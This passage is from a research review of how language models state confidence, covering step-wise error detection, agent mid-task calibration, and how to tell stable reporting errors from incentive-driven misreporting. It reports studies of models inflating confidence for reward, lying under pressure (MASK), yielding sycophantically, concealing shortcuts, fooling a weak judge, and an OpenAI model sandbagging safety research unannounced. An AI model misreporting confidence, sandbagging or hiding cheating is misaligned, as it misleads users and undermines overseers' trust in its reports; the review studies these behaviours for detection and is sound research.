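| Phi-4 | 99.9% | 100.0% | 0.500 |

The AUROC measures how well the on-track rating separates steps before the first error from the error and all later steps. It compares only steps at the same position, because later steps are more likely to come after an error. Without that restriction, the step number alone has an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.74, so counting steps would detect that an error had occurred better than asking any of these models.

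Llama came closest to showing the expected drop. Its rating fell by at least ten points at 8.7% of first errors, but also at 4.1% of comparable steps in error-free attempts. In the other three models, such drops occurred at fewer than 2% of errors. The on-track ratings also did not reflect the combined doubt from all the steps so far. At the first error, Qwen's on-track rating was nine points above the product of its step ratings, because Qwen mostly repeated its rating for the latest step.

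These were small models without the training that teaches reasoning models to check and revise their work, so the results may not apply to larger models or to reasoning models. The prompted format is also a limitation, because a model that must print two percentages after every step may start repeating them even if its activations or token probabilities reflect a problem. Theron did not compare the ratings with token probabilities, or ask the models in a separate request to judge their own steps.

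Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, offer some evidence that activations register errors. They planted a wrong intermediate result in chains of arithmetic and trained probes to detect it. The probes had AUROCs above 0.98 in all five model configurations, while the models' stated confidence took only two values, with similar error rates at both. But the same probes were close to chance at predicting whether the planted error would make the final answer wrong. A planted error is also easier to detect than a model's own, since the model would probably have written something else there. The probes' success on planted errors therefore doesn't show that Theron's models had noticed their own mistakes.

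### Inserting doubt

The second half of Theron's experiment tested whether a low rating would help if someone else supplied it. Theron cut off each flawed solution just after the first wrong step, inserted an on-track rating of 95%, 50% or 10%, and let the model continue. In some runs, the prompt also told the model to re-examine its earlier steps whenever the rating was below 50%.

A low confidence rating helped all four models recover from errors. With the ordinary prompt, lowering the rating from 95% to 10% raised the share of flawed solutions that ended in a right answer from 21.2% to 27.5% for Qwen and from 2.0% to 24.5% for Phi-4. When instructed to recheck, Phi-4 reached 38.5%. No model recovered from more than 43% of errors under any condition, even when the inserted text stated which step was wrong.

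The same low rating also reduced accuracy when the earlier steps were correct. From a correct beginning, Llama reached the right answer 81.8% of the time with a rating of 95%, and 68.8% of the time with a rating of 10%. With the instruction to recheck, the figures were 76.2% and 53.4%. When given both the low rating and the instruction, Llama wrote words such as "wait" or "mistake" in about 92% of continuations, whether or not the step was wrong. It was following the instruction, but a model that checked reliably would have confirmed the correct steps and continued.

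Whether doubt pays therefore depends on how often the step it follows is really wrong. Suppose an outside detector flags steps, and a share $\pi$ of the flagged steps contain an error. Inserting doubt at every flag changes accuracy on the flagged solutions by

$$\pi \times \text{gain} - (1-\pi) \times \text{loss}$$

where the gain is the improvement after wrong steps and the loss is the damage after right ones. This is positive when

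$$\pi > \frac{\text{loss}}{\text{gain} + \text{loss}}$$

| Model and prompt | Gain (points) | Loss (points) | Precision needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ordinary | 6.3 | 3.5 | 36% |
| Qwen, told to recheck | 15.0 | 5.8 | 28% |
| Llama, ordinary | 10.2 | 13.0 | 56% |
| Llama, told to recheck | 15.9 | 22.8 | 59% |
| Mistral, ordinary | 3.7 | 7.6 | 67% |
| Mistral, told to recheck | 2.5 | 11.0 | 81% |
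| Phi-4, ordinary | 22.5 | 18.1 | 45% |
| Phi-4, told to recheck | 35.0 | 9.1 | 21% |

Phi-4's figures are the least certain, because it solved most problems every time and only 25 were left to test.

These thresholds are probably too low. They measure gains against an inserted rating of 95%, whereas a developer would compare inserting doubt with leaving the model's own ratings in place. Llama recovered from 13.4% of errors with its own ratings, compared with 10.6% with the inserted 95%, and Mistral recovered from 6.6% compared with 4.7%. If the losses stay the same, the precision needed with the ordinary prompt rises to about 64% for Llama and 81% for Mistral.

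High precision is hard to achieve because most steps are right. If one step in ten contains a first error, a detector that flags 80% of errors and 10% of right steps has a precision of only 47%. Using ten-point drops in Llama's own confidence as the flag would give a precision of about 19%.

False alarms also accumulate over a long solution. If each correct step has a 5% chance of triggering one, the chance of getting through five correct steps without a false alarm is 77%. Theron counts the other 23% as lost accuracy, which is too pessimistic because a false alarm lowered Llama's accuracy by only 13 points with the ordinary prompt. The expected loss would be closer to three points.

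### Agents halfway through a task

Even if an agent accurately reports its confidence halfway through a task, that confidence may not predict whether it will succeed, because the events that decide the outcome may not have happened yet. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Last Step Matters*, using five open models with 27 billion to a trillion parameters. The agents searched the web to answer hard research questions and stated their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step.

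At the end of a run, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.85, better than token probabilities. Its AUROC was about 0.60 halfway through and still below 0.70 at 90% of the run. Combining stated confidence with four measures based on token probabilities did not improve the early predictions.

Li, Yu and colleagues attribute this to agents changing direction. In one run, an agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% as it tried different search terms, then rose to 95% within three steps of finding the right man. On the English-language browsing questions, the agent explicitly changed direction at least once in 87% of runs, with an average of 8.5 changes per run. Just before the last change, confidence had almost no correlation with the outcome, but five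 steps after it the correlation was 0.3 to 0.5. Steps after the last change are also nearer the end of the run, so this comparison can't fully separate the effect of settling on a direction from that of having more evidence.

Results on coding tasks support the explanation. Commands alter files, which makes it harder to start over, and agents changed direction less often in these tasks. Three of the models had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 at the halfway point of command-line tasks.

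When a task's outcome is decided late, that can explain a low AUROC earlier in the run, but average confidence should still match the success rate. In the research tasks, the agents stated 77% confidence on average at the halfway point and 65% at the end, but succeeded only 31% of the time. The gap in confidence between successful and failed runs did widen toward the end, as expected. Compared with the average over the first 70% of a run, final confidence was 15 points higher in successful runs and 6 points lower in failed ones.

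For research agents, it seems better to act on low confidence after the agent finishes than partway through the task. Li, Yu and colleagues compared two methods. One makes the agent stop and reflect when its confidence drops, while the other lets it finish and restarts the task if its final confidence is low. Restarting gave higher accuracy for a similar number of steps, with both models and on all three question sets.

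Activations may still contain earlier warning signs that agents don't report. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) found that methods trained on activations predicted success in interactive coding tasks better than measures based on the generated text. One of these methods summarises changes in the activations over the whole interaction, so its result doesn't by itself show that a warning was available early.

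### Growing confidence and growing doubt

Studies of software repair disagree on whether models become more or less confident as they work. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked ten OpenAI and Claude models, all since superseded, to estimate their chance of success after every tool call on 499 tasks. All ten were overconfident. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident.

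In the Sonnet models, confidence rose quickly in runs that would succeed and slowly in runs that would fail. AUROC therefore improved at first, then fell below its starting value as confidence in the failing runs caught up. Most of the OpenAI models got somewhat better at distinguishing the two kinds of run as they went on. Reasoning models did no better than the others, though Barkan and colleagues had expected them to.

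In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that confidence fell instead. For 100 coding tasks, they showed a second copy of each model the first copy's work so far and asked how likely the first copy was to succeed. They also asked another copy to review the finished patch.

| Model | 25% of run | 50% | 75% | Finished patch | Actual success |
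|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

A well-calibrated model's average confidence would match the last column throughout. Instead, the averages fell by 20 to 41 points during the run, then jumped when the reviewer saw a finished patch. The drop made the models look better calibrated because most runs fail, but confidence did little to distinguish successful runs from failed ones. Average confidence in the two groups stayed within five points, and AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.64.

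The two studies used different models, tasks and questions. Barkan and colleagues had the agent rate itself, while Kaddour and colleagues had an onlooker consider, among other things, whether the agent showed signs of confusion. A partial run full of failed attempts looks bad to such an onlooker, and a tidy patch looks good to a reviewer who can't run it. Being unable to run the patch may also explain why final ratings were much less informative for patches, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58, than for the research tasks, where an agent can often find a page that confirms its answer.

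### Longer reasoning before a single rating

Ratings can still improve when a model reasons at length and rates its answer once, at the end. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same foundations. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. (The published tables give identical figures for two of them, QwQ and Qwen3, which looks like a copying error, so the count may be slightly off.)

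Greater skill does not explain the whole improvement. On trivia questions, a reasoning version of Qwen 2.5 32B was about as accurate as the ordinary version (72.7% against 71.8%), but its calibration error (ECE) was much lower, at 0.042 against 0.129. Yoon and colleagues also cut the reasoning off at successive points and asked for an answer and a confidence rating. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as the reasoning went on, while that of ordinary models did not. When they removed passages in which a model explored alternatives or backtracked, calibration got worse.

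In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) propose that a model's final confidence rating summarises the alternatives it has written down. They controlled how long a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model worked on 270 questions, adding "Wait" whenever it was about to stop early. Without reasoning, its ratings had an AUROC of 0.56. On factual questions, about 220 tokens of reasoning raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84, although accuracy hardly changed.

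They then gave GPT-4o mini the reasoning, without the final answer or rating, and had it list the candidate answers and estimate how likely DeepSeek was to choose each one. The entropy of those estimates predicted DeepSeek's errors with an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for DeepSeek's own ratings after the same 3,400 tokens of reasoning.

The near-match suggests that most of the useful information was in the text by then. Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no usable sense of its uncertainty until it writes out alternatives, which is too strong because Gemma 3's immediate ratings on trivia were clearly better than chance. The correlation between the reader's scores and DeepSeek's ratings was also only 0.57, so the two were not interchangeable. Because DeepSeek was prompted to keep reassessing its confidence as it reasoned, the reader could have picked up remarks such as "I'm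 pretty confident" as well as the spread of alternatives.

A model's confidence rating does not always reflect the doubt it expresses while reasoning. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) found that the ratings of a small model that reasons about images did not consistently fall when it hesitated. In one example, the model hesitated six times, gave a wrong answer and rated its confidence 9 out of 10. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) found that token probabilities fall at words such as "Wait" but recover within about 50 tokens, in the same way in right and wrong solutions. Wrong solutions contained slightly more of these words, 6.7 per thousand tokens against 5.8 on one set of mathematics problems. Counting these words may therefore help a little in identifying wrong solutions, but measuring the size of each dip does not.

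Reasoning can also make a model more confident in a wrong answer. In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), the probability that a vision-language model gave to its eventual answer rose at a similar rate whether the answer was right or wrong. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was substantially worse calibrated on logic problems after solving them than before. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash's overconfidence on climate statements rose from 6 to 21 points as its reasoning budget grew from zero to 384 tokens. However, in that test the model judged how confident experts were in each statement rather than how confident it was in its own answer.

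So more reasoning helps when it brings up real alternatives but can hurt when it only adds arguments for the first idea. These results concern ratings given after the reasoning, unlike the reversal Miao and Ungar found.

### Training models to signal doubt as they work

Calibration rewards usually score a confidence rating against the answer it accompanies. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) instead scored the rating at every step against the task's final outcome. The agent was Qwen 2.5 7B, working in simulated households, text adventures and an online shop.

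When Hathidara trained on recorded runs, the AUROC of the step ratings rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. But failing runs tend to be long, and a predictor that used only the step number and output length scored 0.79 to 0.86. After Hathidara removed what those two features could predict, the trained ratings still scored 0.63 to 0.81, so they contained information beyond step number and output length.

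Training in the live household environment reduced ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12 and raised AUROC in the first three steps by 0.05 to 0.10. Most of the AUROC gain came from recognising at the start which tasks the agent would fail. Telling successful from failed attempts at the same task remained difficult, and an agent needs that ability to notice an error when it occurs.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model to write an "uncertain" marker while reasoning about factual questions. A right answer earned 5 points without a marker and 3.5 with one. A wrong answer earned 0 with a marker and −2 without. If the chance of being right is $p$, using the marker pays when

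$$3.5p > 5p - 2(1-p)$$

which means when $p$ is below about 57%. The marker is therefore a yes-or-no confidence report with a fixed threshold.

Across six sets of questions, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, partly because the untrained model often failed to end with an answer in the required format. In a separate comparison, the system built on the marker flagged 88% of wrong answers, and 80% of the answers it flagged were wrong.

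The markers appeared throughout the reasoning, which Guo, Gu and colleagues take as a sign that the model flags risky steps as they arise. But the reward depended only on whether a marker appeared anywhere and whether the final answer was right, so a marker in the wrong place received the same reward as one beside the error. Showing that the model had learned to locate its errors would require comparing the markers with the first wrong step, as Theron did with ratings.

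They also trained a version that rated its confidence once, after reasoning, and compared using this rating with using the marker of doubt during reasoning to decide when to look up more evidence. Using the final rating gave 41.6% exactly correct answers, with lookups on 48% of questions. Using the marker gave 40.9%, with lookups on 61%. On these questions, signalling doubt during reasoning had no measurable advantage over a well-trained rating at the end.

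## Telling a stable reporting error from an alignment failure

Suppose a model states 90% confidence on answers that are right 70% of the time. It may add 20 points to every internal estimate. It may have learned falsehoods from its training text and be as confident in them internally as it states. Or it may inflate the number because people are more likely to use an answer that sounds sure. Each of these can produce the same point on a calibration plot, so the plot alone can't show which one is the cause.

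For a user, the important question is whether the relation between stated confidence and the internal signal stays the same from one situation to the next. Let $c$ be the stated confidence, $s$ the internal signal, and $k$ the context, meaning who is asking, what is at stake and what earns a reward. Stable monitoring means that

$$c = f(s) + \text{noise}$$

with the same rising function $f$ in every context. In an alignment failure, the context changes the report even when the internal signal is the same:

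$$c = f(s, k) + \text{noise}$$

"Stable monitoring" and "alignment failure" are working definitions, and there seems to be no agreed criterion for telling the two apart. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) offers the nearest published one. It compares the confidence a model states in response to a plain prompt with the confidence it states in a game that rewards it for being trusted, and counts the difference as manipulation.

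These definitions depend on how a model behaves in use, not on what caused the behavior. If human raters prefer confident wording, training on their preferences might add 20 points to every confidence report. Although a reward would have caused that error, a user could still correct it by subtracting 20 points in any conversation.

### Five kinds of departure

| Departure | Shape of the curve | Internal signals | Remedy |
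|---|---|---|---|
| Constant shift | Parallel to the diagonal | Keep the same order as the reports | Subtract the shift |
| Tilt with difficulty | Confidence too high on hard questions, too low on easy ones | Keep roughly the same order as the reports but vary more | Correct the slope as well as the level |
| Saturation | One or two points near the top of the scale | May still separate right answers from wrong ones | Use the internal signal, or retrain the report |
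| Shared error | Far below the diagonal on some topics | As high as the stated confidence | Add knowledge, or check those topics elsewhere |
| Incentive-dependent report | Moves when the incentive or audience changes | Stay where they were | Change what earns the reward, or ask when nothing depends on the number |

A constant shift in stated confidence keeps the answers in the same order, so the user loses nothing once someone has measured the shift, except at the top of the scale. A model that adds 20 points has to state 100% for every answer with a real chance above 80%, so the user can't tell those answers apart. The larger the shift, the more answers this affects.

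The hard-easy effect that Michael and colleagues measured, overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones, is also correctable if stated confidence still rises with the real chance of being right. Suppose a model states 30 points plus 0.6 times that chance, so it states 48% when the chance is 30% and 84% when the chance is 90%. Subtracting 30 and dividing by 0.6 recovers the real chance. The correction must be based on questions of varied difficulty. Someone who looked only at the easy questions might conclude that the model is underconfident by 6 points and raise the 48% to 54%, which is further from the truth. The correction can't recover information already lost to random noise, but the remaining information is still usable.

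Saturation is worse, because no formula can recover differences in confidence from identical numbers. If a model states 100% for every answer, its stated confidence is no more useful for monitoring than that of a model that lies. But saturation can arise without any intent to deceive, from a habit of writing round numbers, high scores in the prompt's examples or a lack of low ratings in the training data. The model's internal uncertainty signal may also be intact, which is why Miao and Ungar could improve stated confidence by steering it towards a probe's estimate.

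Stated confidence can also vary without being informative. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tests whether a model's stated confidence predicts whether its answers are correct. For five of six frontier models on its task, confidence was either unrelated or negatively related to correctness. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so the stated number depended mostly on which model was answering.

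When the internal signal is wrong too, the model has made what Yona and colleagues call an honest mistake, which reflects a limit of its knowledge rather than its reporting. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) argues that ignorance doesn't excuse confidence, and that a player who can't work out the hidden state of a game should report low confidence. In a game with hidden information, only 1 of the 62 captures that one model made at high stated confidence was correct. The argument is right for such a game, because the player knows from the rules that some information is missing, whereas a model with a misconception has no such warning. But if the model's internal signal was also high, it made a bad inference and then reported its confidence faithfully.

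A model is misreporting its confidence only if the report depends on incentives, so that the model gives different numbers for the same internal state depending on the effect the number will have. A fixed correction doesn't work in this case, because the right correction changes with circumstances the user may not know about.

A report that changes with the prompt doesn't by itself show an alignment failure, because irrelevant wording changes reports too. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) points out that models' choices shift in response to cues with no social content, such as a repeated claim. A test of social pressure therefore needs a control that contains the same claim without attributing it to anyone.

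### Two models with the same calibration error

In a hypothetical test, models A and B each answer the same 200 questions. For both models, the internal signal is 0.8 on 100 of the questions, and 80 of those answers are right. The signal is 0.4 on the other 100, and 40 of those answers are right. Each model states its confidence in two settings: one where a user will use the stated number to decide whether to use the answer, and one where nothing depends on the number.

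| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated when a user is deciding | 100% and 60% | 80% and 80% |
| ECE when a user is deciding | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Stated when nothing depends on it | 100% and 60% | 80% and 40% |
| ECE when nothing depends on it | 0.20 | 0 |

When a user is deciding whether to accept an answer, model A's stated confidence is 20 points too high in each group. Model B states 80% for every answer and is right 60% of the time, so its confidence is also 20 points too high overall. Unlike A, whose error is constant, B inflates its confidence in weaker answers when someone might reject them.

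On an ordinary benchmark, where nothing depends on the stated confidence, B would look perfectly calibrated and A would look poorly calibrated. Subtracting 20 points from A's stated confidence corrects it in both settings. B's benchmark results would show no need for a correction, and even lowering every 80% to 60% wouldn't show the user which answers to check.

While a user is deciding, AUROC is 0.71 for A and 0.50 for B, but this difference doesn't show that an incentive is the cause. A third model that stated 80% for every answer in both settings would have the same ECE and AUROC as B while a user is deciding. Only results from the second setting can distinguish a model that inflates its stated confidence from one that always states the same confidence.

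### Paying for confidence

Arghal and colleagues built a working version of this comparison. In their game, a user can do a task herself, which always succeeds, or delegate it to an AI agent, which may fail. A finished task is worth 1.00, doing it herself costs 0.50, and the agent charges 0.10 whether or not it succeeds. If the agent's chance of success is $p$, delegating pays when

$$p - 0.10 > 1.00 - 0.50$$

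which means when $p$ is above 60%. The agent knows whether its chance is 85% or 15%, and it reports one of those two figures. The user learns whether the agent can do the task only if she delegates.

Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium of the two-round game. If the user assumed the agent was honest, she would blame bad luck for any failure after a high report, so the agent could inflate its reports without harming its reputation.

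In one experiment, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, took the agent's place and was told its true chance of success on each task, so poor self-assessment could not explain a false report. The model reported 85% on 56% of the tasks where its chance was 15%, and on 98% of the tasks where its chance was 85%.

If half of all tasks are easy, this model's real chance of success when it reports 85% is about 60%, which is almost exactly where delegating stops being worthwhile. A user who knew about the inflation could lower the figure to 60% but couldn't tell which tasks were easy. Arghal and colleagues calculate that, over the whole game, a trusting user loses 68% of what she would have gained from an honest agent. About 71% of that loss comes from information that even a user who knows the reporting rule can't recover.

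The effect also appeared on real mathematics questions, where nobody told the model its chances. The model's average stated confidence exceeded its accuracy by 9.6 points outside the game and by 19.2 points inside it. The difference in average confidence between right and wrong answers fell from 28.5 points outside the game to 13.9 inside it. The model answered each question again inside the game, under a longer prompt, so some of the wider gap between confidence and accuracy could come from more wrong answers rather than inflated reports.

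A bigger reservation is that the prompt described the model as "STRATEGIC", stated that such an agent's report need not match the truth, and instructed the model to maximise its payoff. The experiment shows that gpt-oss-120b will misreport its confidence for a reward when prompted this way, but not how often a model would do so in ordinary use.

Raising the stakes has less effect when the reward doesn't depend on the stated confidence. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) scored answers much as Kalai and colleagues propose, with a penalty for wrong answers but not for abstaining. Under this scoring, answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 50% at a penalty of 1, or above 99% at a penalty of 100. As the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100, the models' stated confidence hardly changed, and they still answered almost everything.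 On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more, Gemini 3 Flash averaged −0.52, adjusted for the size of the penalty. It would have averaged −0.17 if a program had decided when to answer by applying the right threshold to the model's stated confidence.

By the definitions above, this result shows stable monitoring combined with poor decisions. It also leaves open Kumaran's proposal that stated confidence reflects readiness to commit, because the penalties barely changed the models' readiness to answer either.

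An incentive can make a report more informative. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models bet a fictional currency on their judgements. They were right about 99% of the time when they bet at least 40,000 coins, and much less often when they bet small amounts. A bettor that overstates its confidence loses coins when its answer is wrong, whereas the agent in the Confidence Game collects its fee whether or not it is right.

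### Separating lies from errors

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for telling a lie from an error. It defines a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes, made with the intent that someone accept it as true. An inaccuracy is a belief that differs from the facts. A model can therefore be wrong without lying, or lie even when its beliefs are accurate.

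Each of the 1,500 test items centres on a checkable claim, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. One prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the claim, for instance by asking for material that would help someone's case. Other prompts ask about it neutrally three times, and yes-or-no claims get two further indirect questions. If the neutral answers conflict, the benchmark records that the model has no belief and doesn't count its reply to the first prompt as a lie. Another language model extracts the claim from each reply, and a program compares the extracted claims. The final verdicts agreed with human labels 86.4% of the time on a sample of 150.

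Ren and colleagues list ten models from early 2025 or earlier, which lied on 27% to 63% of items. Across a wider group of 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The scores are now dated, but the test is still in use. Anthropic used it to compare five models in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of that card.

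MASK doesn't measure stated confidence, but the same design would work for it. An experimenter could collect one confidence rating under neutral conditions and another when something depends on the rating, then compare the two. Ren and colleagues exclude pressure prompts that offer new evidence, because evidence could change the belief itself. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) similarly recommends keeping the task fixed and varying only the wording of the incentive.

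A weakness in the design would also carry over. MASK treats the model's answer without pressure as its belief, but that answer is still an output. A model that inflated its confidence equally with and without pressure would pass, and only an internal signal could reveal the inflation.

### Confidence under criticism and in debate

A model that becomes less sure when a user objects may be telling the user what they want to hear, or it may be treating the objection as evidence. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used answer probabilities to examine this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city, received advice from a fictitious second model along with that model's accuracy, and chose again.

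Bayes' theorem gives the right response to such advice. If a model is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63$$

When Gemma could not see its first answer, opposing advice on average moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have. In this example, a drop that large would take its confidence to 37% and reverse the answer. Supporting advice had nearly the right effect, with a ratio of 1.10. Showing Gemma its first answer instead made it overconfident, by 21 points even when it received no new information.

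Both errors are serious, but they occur in the internal signal. Gemma's answer probability moved too far, so a report that matched it would have been faithful. A change in stated confidence under criticism is therefore evidence of misreporting only once someone has checked that the internal signal did not change.

*It's Not Always Sycophancy* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a related check on answers. Seven models were asked the same multiple-choice questions many times to see how much their answers varied, and then a user suggested a new wrong option. On business questions, GPT-5.4 gave way 13.9% of the time when all its sampled answers had agreed and 29.9% of the time when they had not. For Llama 3.3 70B on economics questions, the figures were 7.0% and 77.2%.

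Guo and colleagues call it "pure sycophancy" when a model gives way despite unanimous samples. That label is too strong, because a model can be uncertain even when all its samples agree. A model that gives a different answer 1% of the time will still give the same answer in all of 100 samples on 37% of questions. The study also lacks a control in which a new option appears without a speaker, so some of the effect could come from the new option itself. Still, models often abandoned answers that their samples overwhelmingly supported, and uncertainty alone is unlikely to explain all of that.

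Asking a model to state its confidence with each answer can make it easier to talk out of that answer. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) reports this effect in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset.

Stated confidence rises during debate. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten models, all since superseded, argued policy questions over three rounds and privately stated their chance of winning after each speech. Only one side can win, so the average should be 50%, but it rose from 72.9% to 83.3%. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended at 75% or higher. Even when models debated copies of themselves and were told in the prompt that their chance was exactly 50%, their stated chance rose from 50.0% to 57.1%.

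One version of the experiment tested whether models state different confidence when their opponent can see it. When copies of the same model debated and could see each other's stated confidence, the average rose from 63.5% to 74.2%. When stated confidence was private, the average rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. Prasad and Nguyen suspect strategic reporting because the models' private written reasoning sometimes gave a different figure from the one they stated. Among cases with a figure to compare, this happened in 20.4% when stated confidence was public and 17.6% when it was private. That difference is small, and the averages hardly differ. The inflation seems more likely to come from writing three speeches for one side than from bluffing the opponent.

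### Training models to confess

If rewards can distort a model's report, a developer could reward the report separately. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to do this with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, it is prompted to write a confession, in which it lists the instructions the answer should have followed, judges whether the answer followed them, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that admits to cheating keeps any reward it earned by cheating.

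In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average. That figure appears to count all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If the model misbehaved in a quarter of cases, it would have concealed or missed about 18% of its misbehaviour.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model might not learn to deceive the second judge as well. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing and a trick has a 50% chance, so the trick earns more reward on average. Denying the trick in the confession might also fool the second judge half the time. But a true admission is easy to write and verify, so the judge should accept it more often.

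In one experiment, OpenAI used a weak judge to grade both the model's answers and its confessions. The model learned to fool the judge about the number of words in each sentence of its answers, while its confessions about those sentences became almost perfectly accurate.

Sam Marks, who leads a group at Anthropic that studies similar training, doubts that these results show greater honesty. The tests tempted the model to misbehave but gave it no clear reason to lie about it afterwards, and it already confessed fairly well before training. OpenAI attributes almost all of the missed confessions to genuine confusion, and Wu later reported that the untrained model hadn't deliberately left anything out. Marks thinks that, with no dishonesty to remove, the training probably made the confessions more thorough. The follow-up by Barak and colleagues fits that reading, since the main change was that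 the model went from being unsure about the bad behaviour to naming it as a failure. Wu replies that the weak-judge experiment did involve real cheating. But OpenAI ran no version of that experiment without confession training, so the confessions might have been accurate even without it.

Marks wants honesty training tested on models that lie when asked before they receive it. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, 2026) reports such a test. Questioning the trained model detected its hidden objectives almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.98 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms), while the untrained model lied and scored 0. According to Marks, however, Li's method also trained the model to lie in half of its first answers, and the honesty training had almost no effect without that step.

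The same objection applies to training for calibration. A lower ECE shows that a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy more closely, but the model may still inflate its confidence when doing so is rewarded. To show that training had stopped this, a developer would need to start with a model that inflates its reports and run something like the Confidence Game before and after the training.

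Two recent company reports describe related failures of disclosure, though neither company measured stated confidence. In October 2026, Google reported that accidentally penalizing a model's written reasoning made it mention its shortcuts less often, but Google did not show that the model took fewer shortcuts. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models did weaker work on some safety research without saying so.

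### Whether misreporting needs intent

Some would call every kind of miscalibration a failure of honesty, since a model that states 95% confidence and is right 60% of the time misleads its user whatever the cause. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) comes close to this position, arguing that training on human preferences rewards the appearance of knowledge, so models make confident assertions with no regard for whether they are true. On this view, a model with well-calibrated internal confidence still misleads its users if, for example, that confidence is 70% and it gets 35 of 50 answers right but words every answer as plain fact.

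That example is convincing, but its fault is that the wording hides the estimate. If every miscalibration counted as dishonesty, a model would be dishonest for holding a misconception and would become more honest once it learned the fact. Ren and colleagues object to this confusion because it lets developers present greater knowledge as greater honesty. It also obscures the remedy, since subtraction can correct a constant shift but not a misconception, which requires better information. The broad view is more persuasive when applied to developers, because a company that knows its model's confidence figures are 20 points too high and displays them uncorrected misleads its users, even though the model's reporting is stable.

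The opposite view is that a model's report is dishonest only if the model intends to deceive. Ren and colleagues include intent in their definition of lying, although their benchmark builds intent into the scenarios and doesn't test for it. DeVilling denies that models have intentions and describes their false confidence as indifference to truth.

Intent to deceive may be the right standard for calling something a lie, but it is too narrow for deciding whether to trust a model's stated confidence. A model could learn from its raters to sound surer whenever a customer seems anxious, without planning to. Its stated confidence would still depend on the audience, and its users would need the same protection as if it had planned to deceive them. An experimenter can detect that dependence without settling what models intend.

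Intent would be hard to establish even in the clearest case. In the Confidence Game, gpt-oss-120b estimated its payoff from each possible report and chose the one with the higher estimate 95% of the time. The model was pursuing a goal set by the prompt, although its choices look like deliberate deception.

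## Detecting departures from the expected curve

To detect a change in a model's confidence reports, a developer needs an earlier baseline of the model's accuracy at each level of stated confidence, measured on questions with known answers. The diagonal, where accuracy equals stated confidence, is a poor substitute because most models deviate from it from the start. If a model's 90% answers have always been right 80% of the time, comparing it with the diagonal would keep showing a discrepancy even though the model hadn't changed.

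### A baseline for each kind of question

A single curve for the whole model can hide opposite errors that cancel. Suppose a model states 80% confidence in each of 200 answers and gets 95 of 100 history questions right but only 65 of 100 law questions. It is perfectly calibrated overall but 15 points underconfident on history and 15 points overconfident on law.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, look for such groups without knowing in advance how to divide the questions. They define the miscalibration at a question $x$ as

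$$\delta(x) = E[\,Y - f(X) \mid X = x\,]$$

where $f(X)$ is the confidence and $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A negative value means overconfidence. One answer reveals very little about $\delta$, so the method averages over similar questions. A small network learns which questions to treat as similar by pushing these local averages as far from zero as it can. A penalty discourages it from forming groups so small that their averages reflect only luck.

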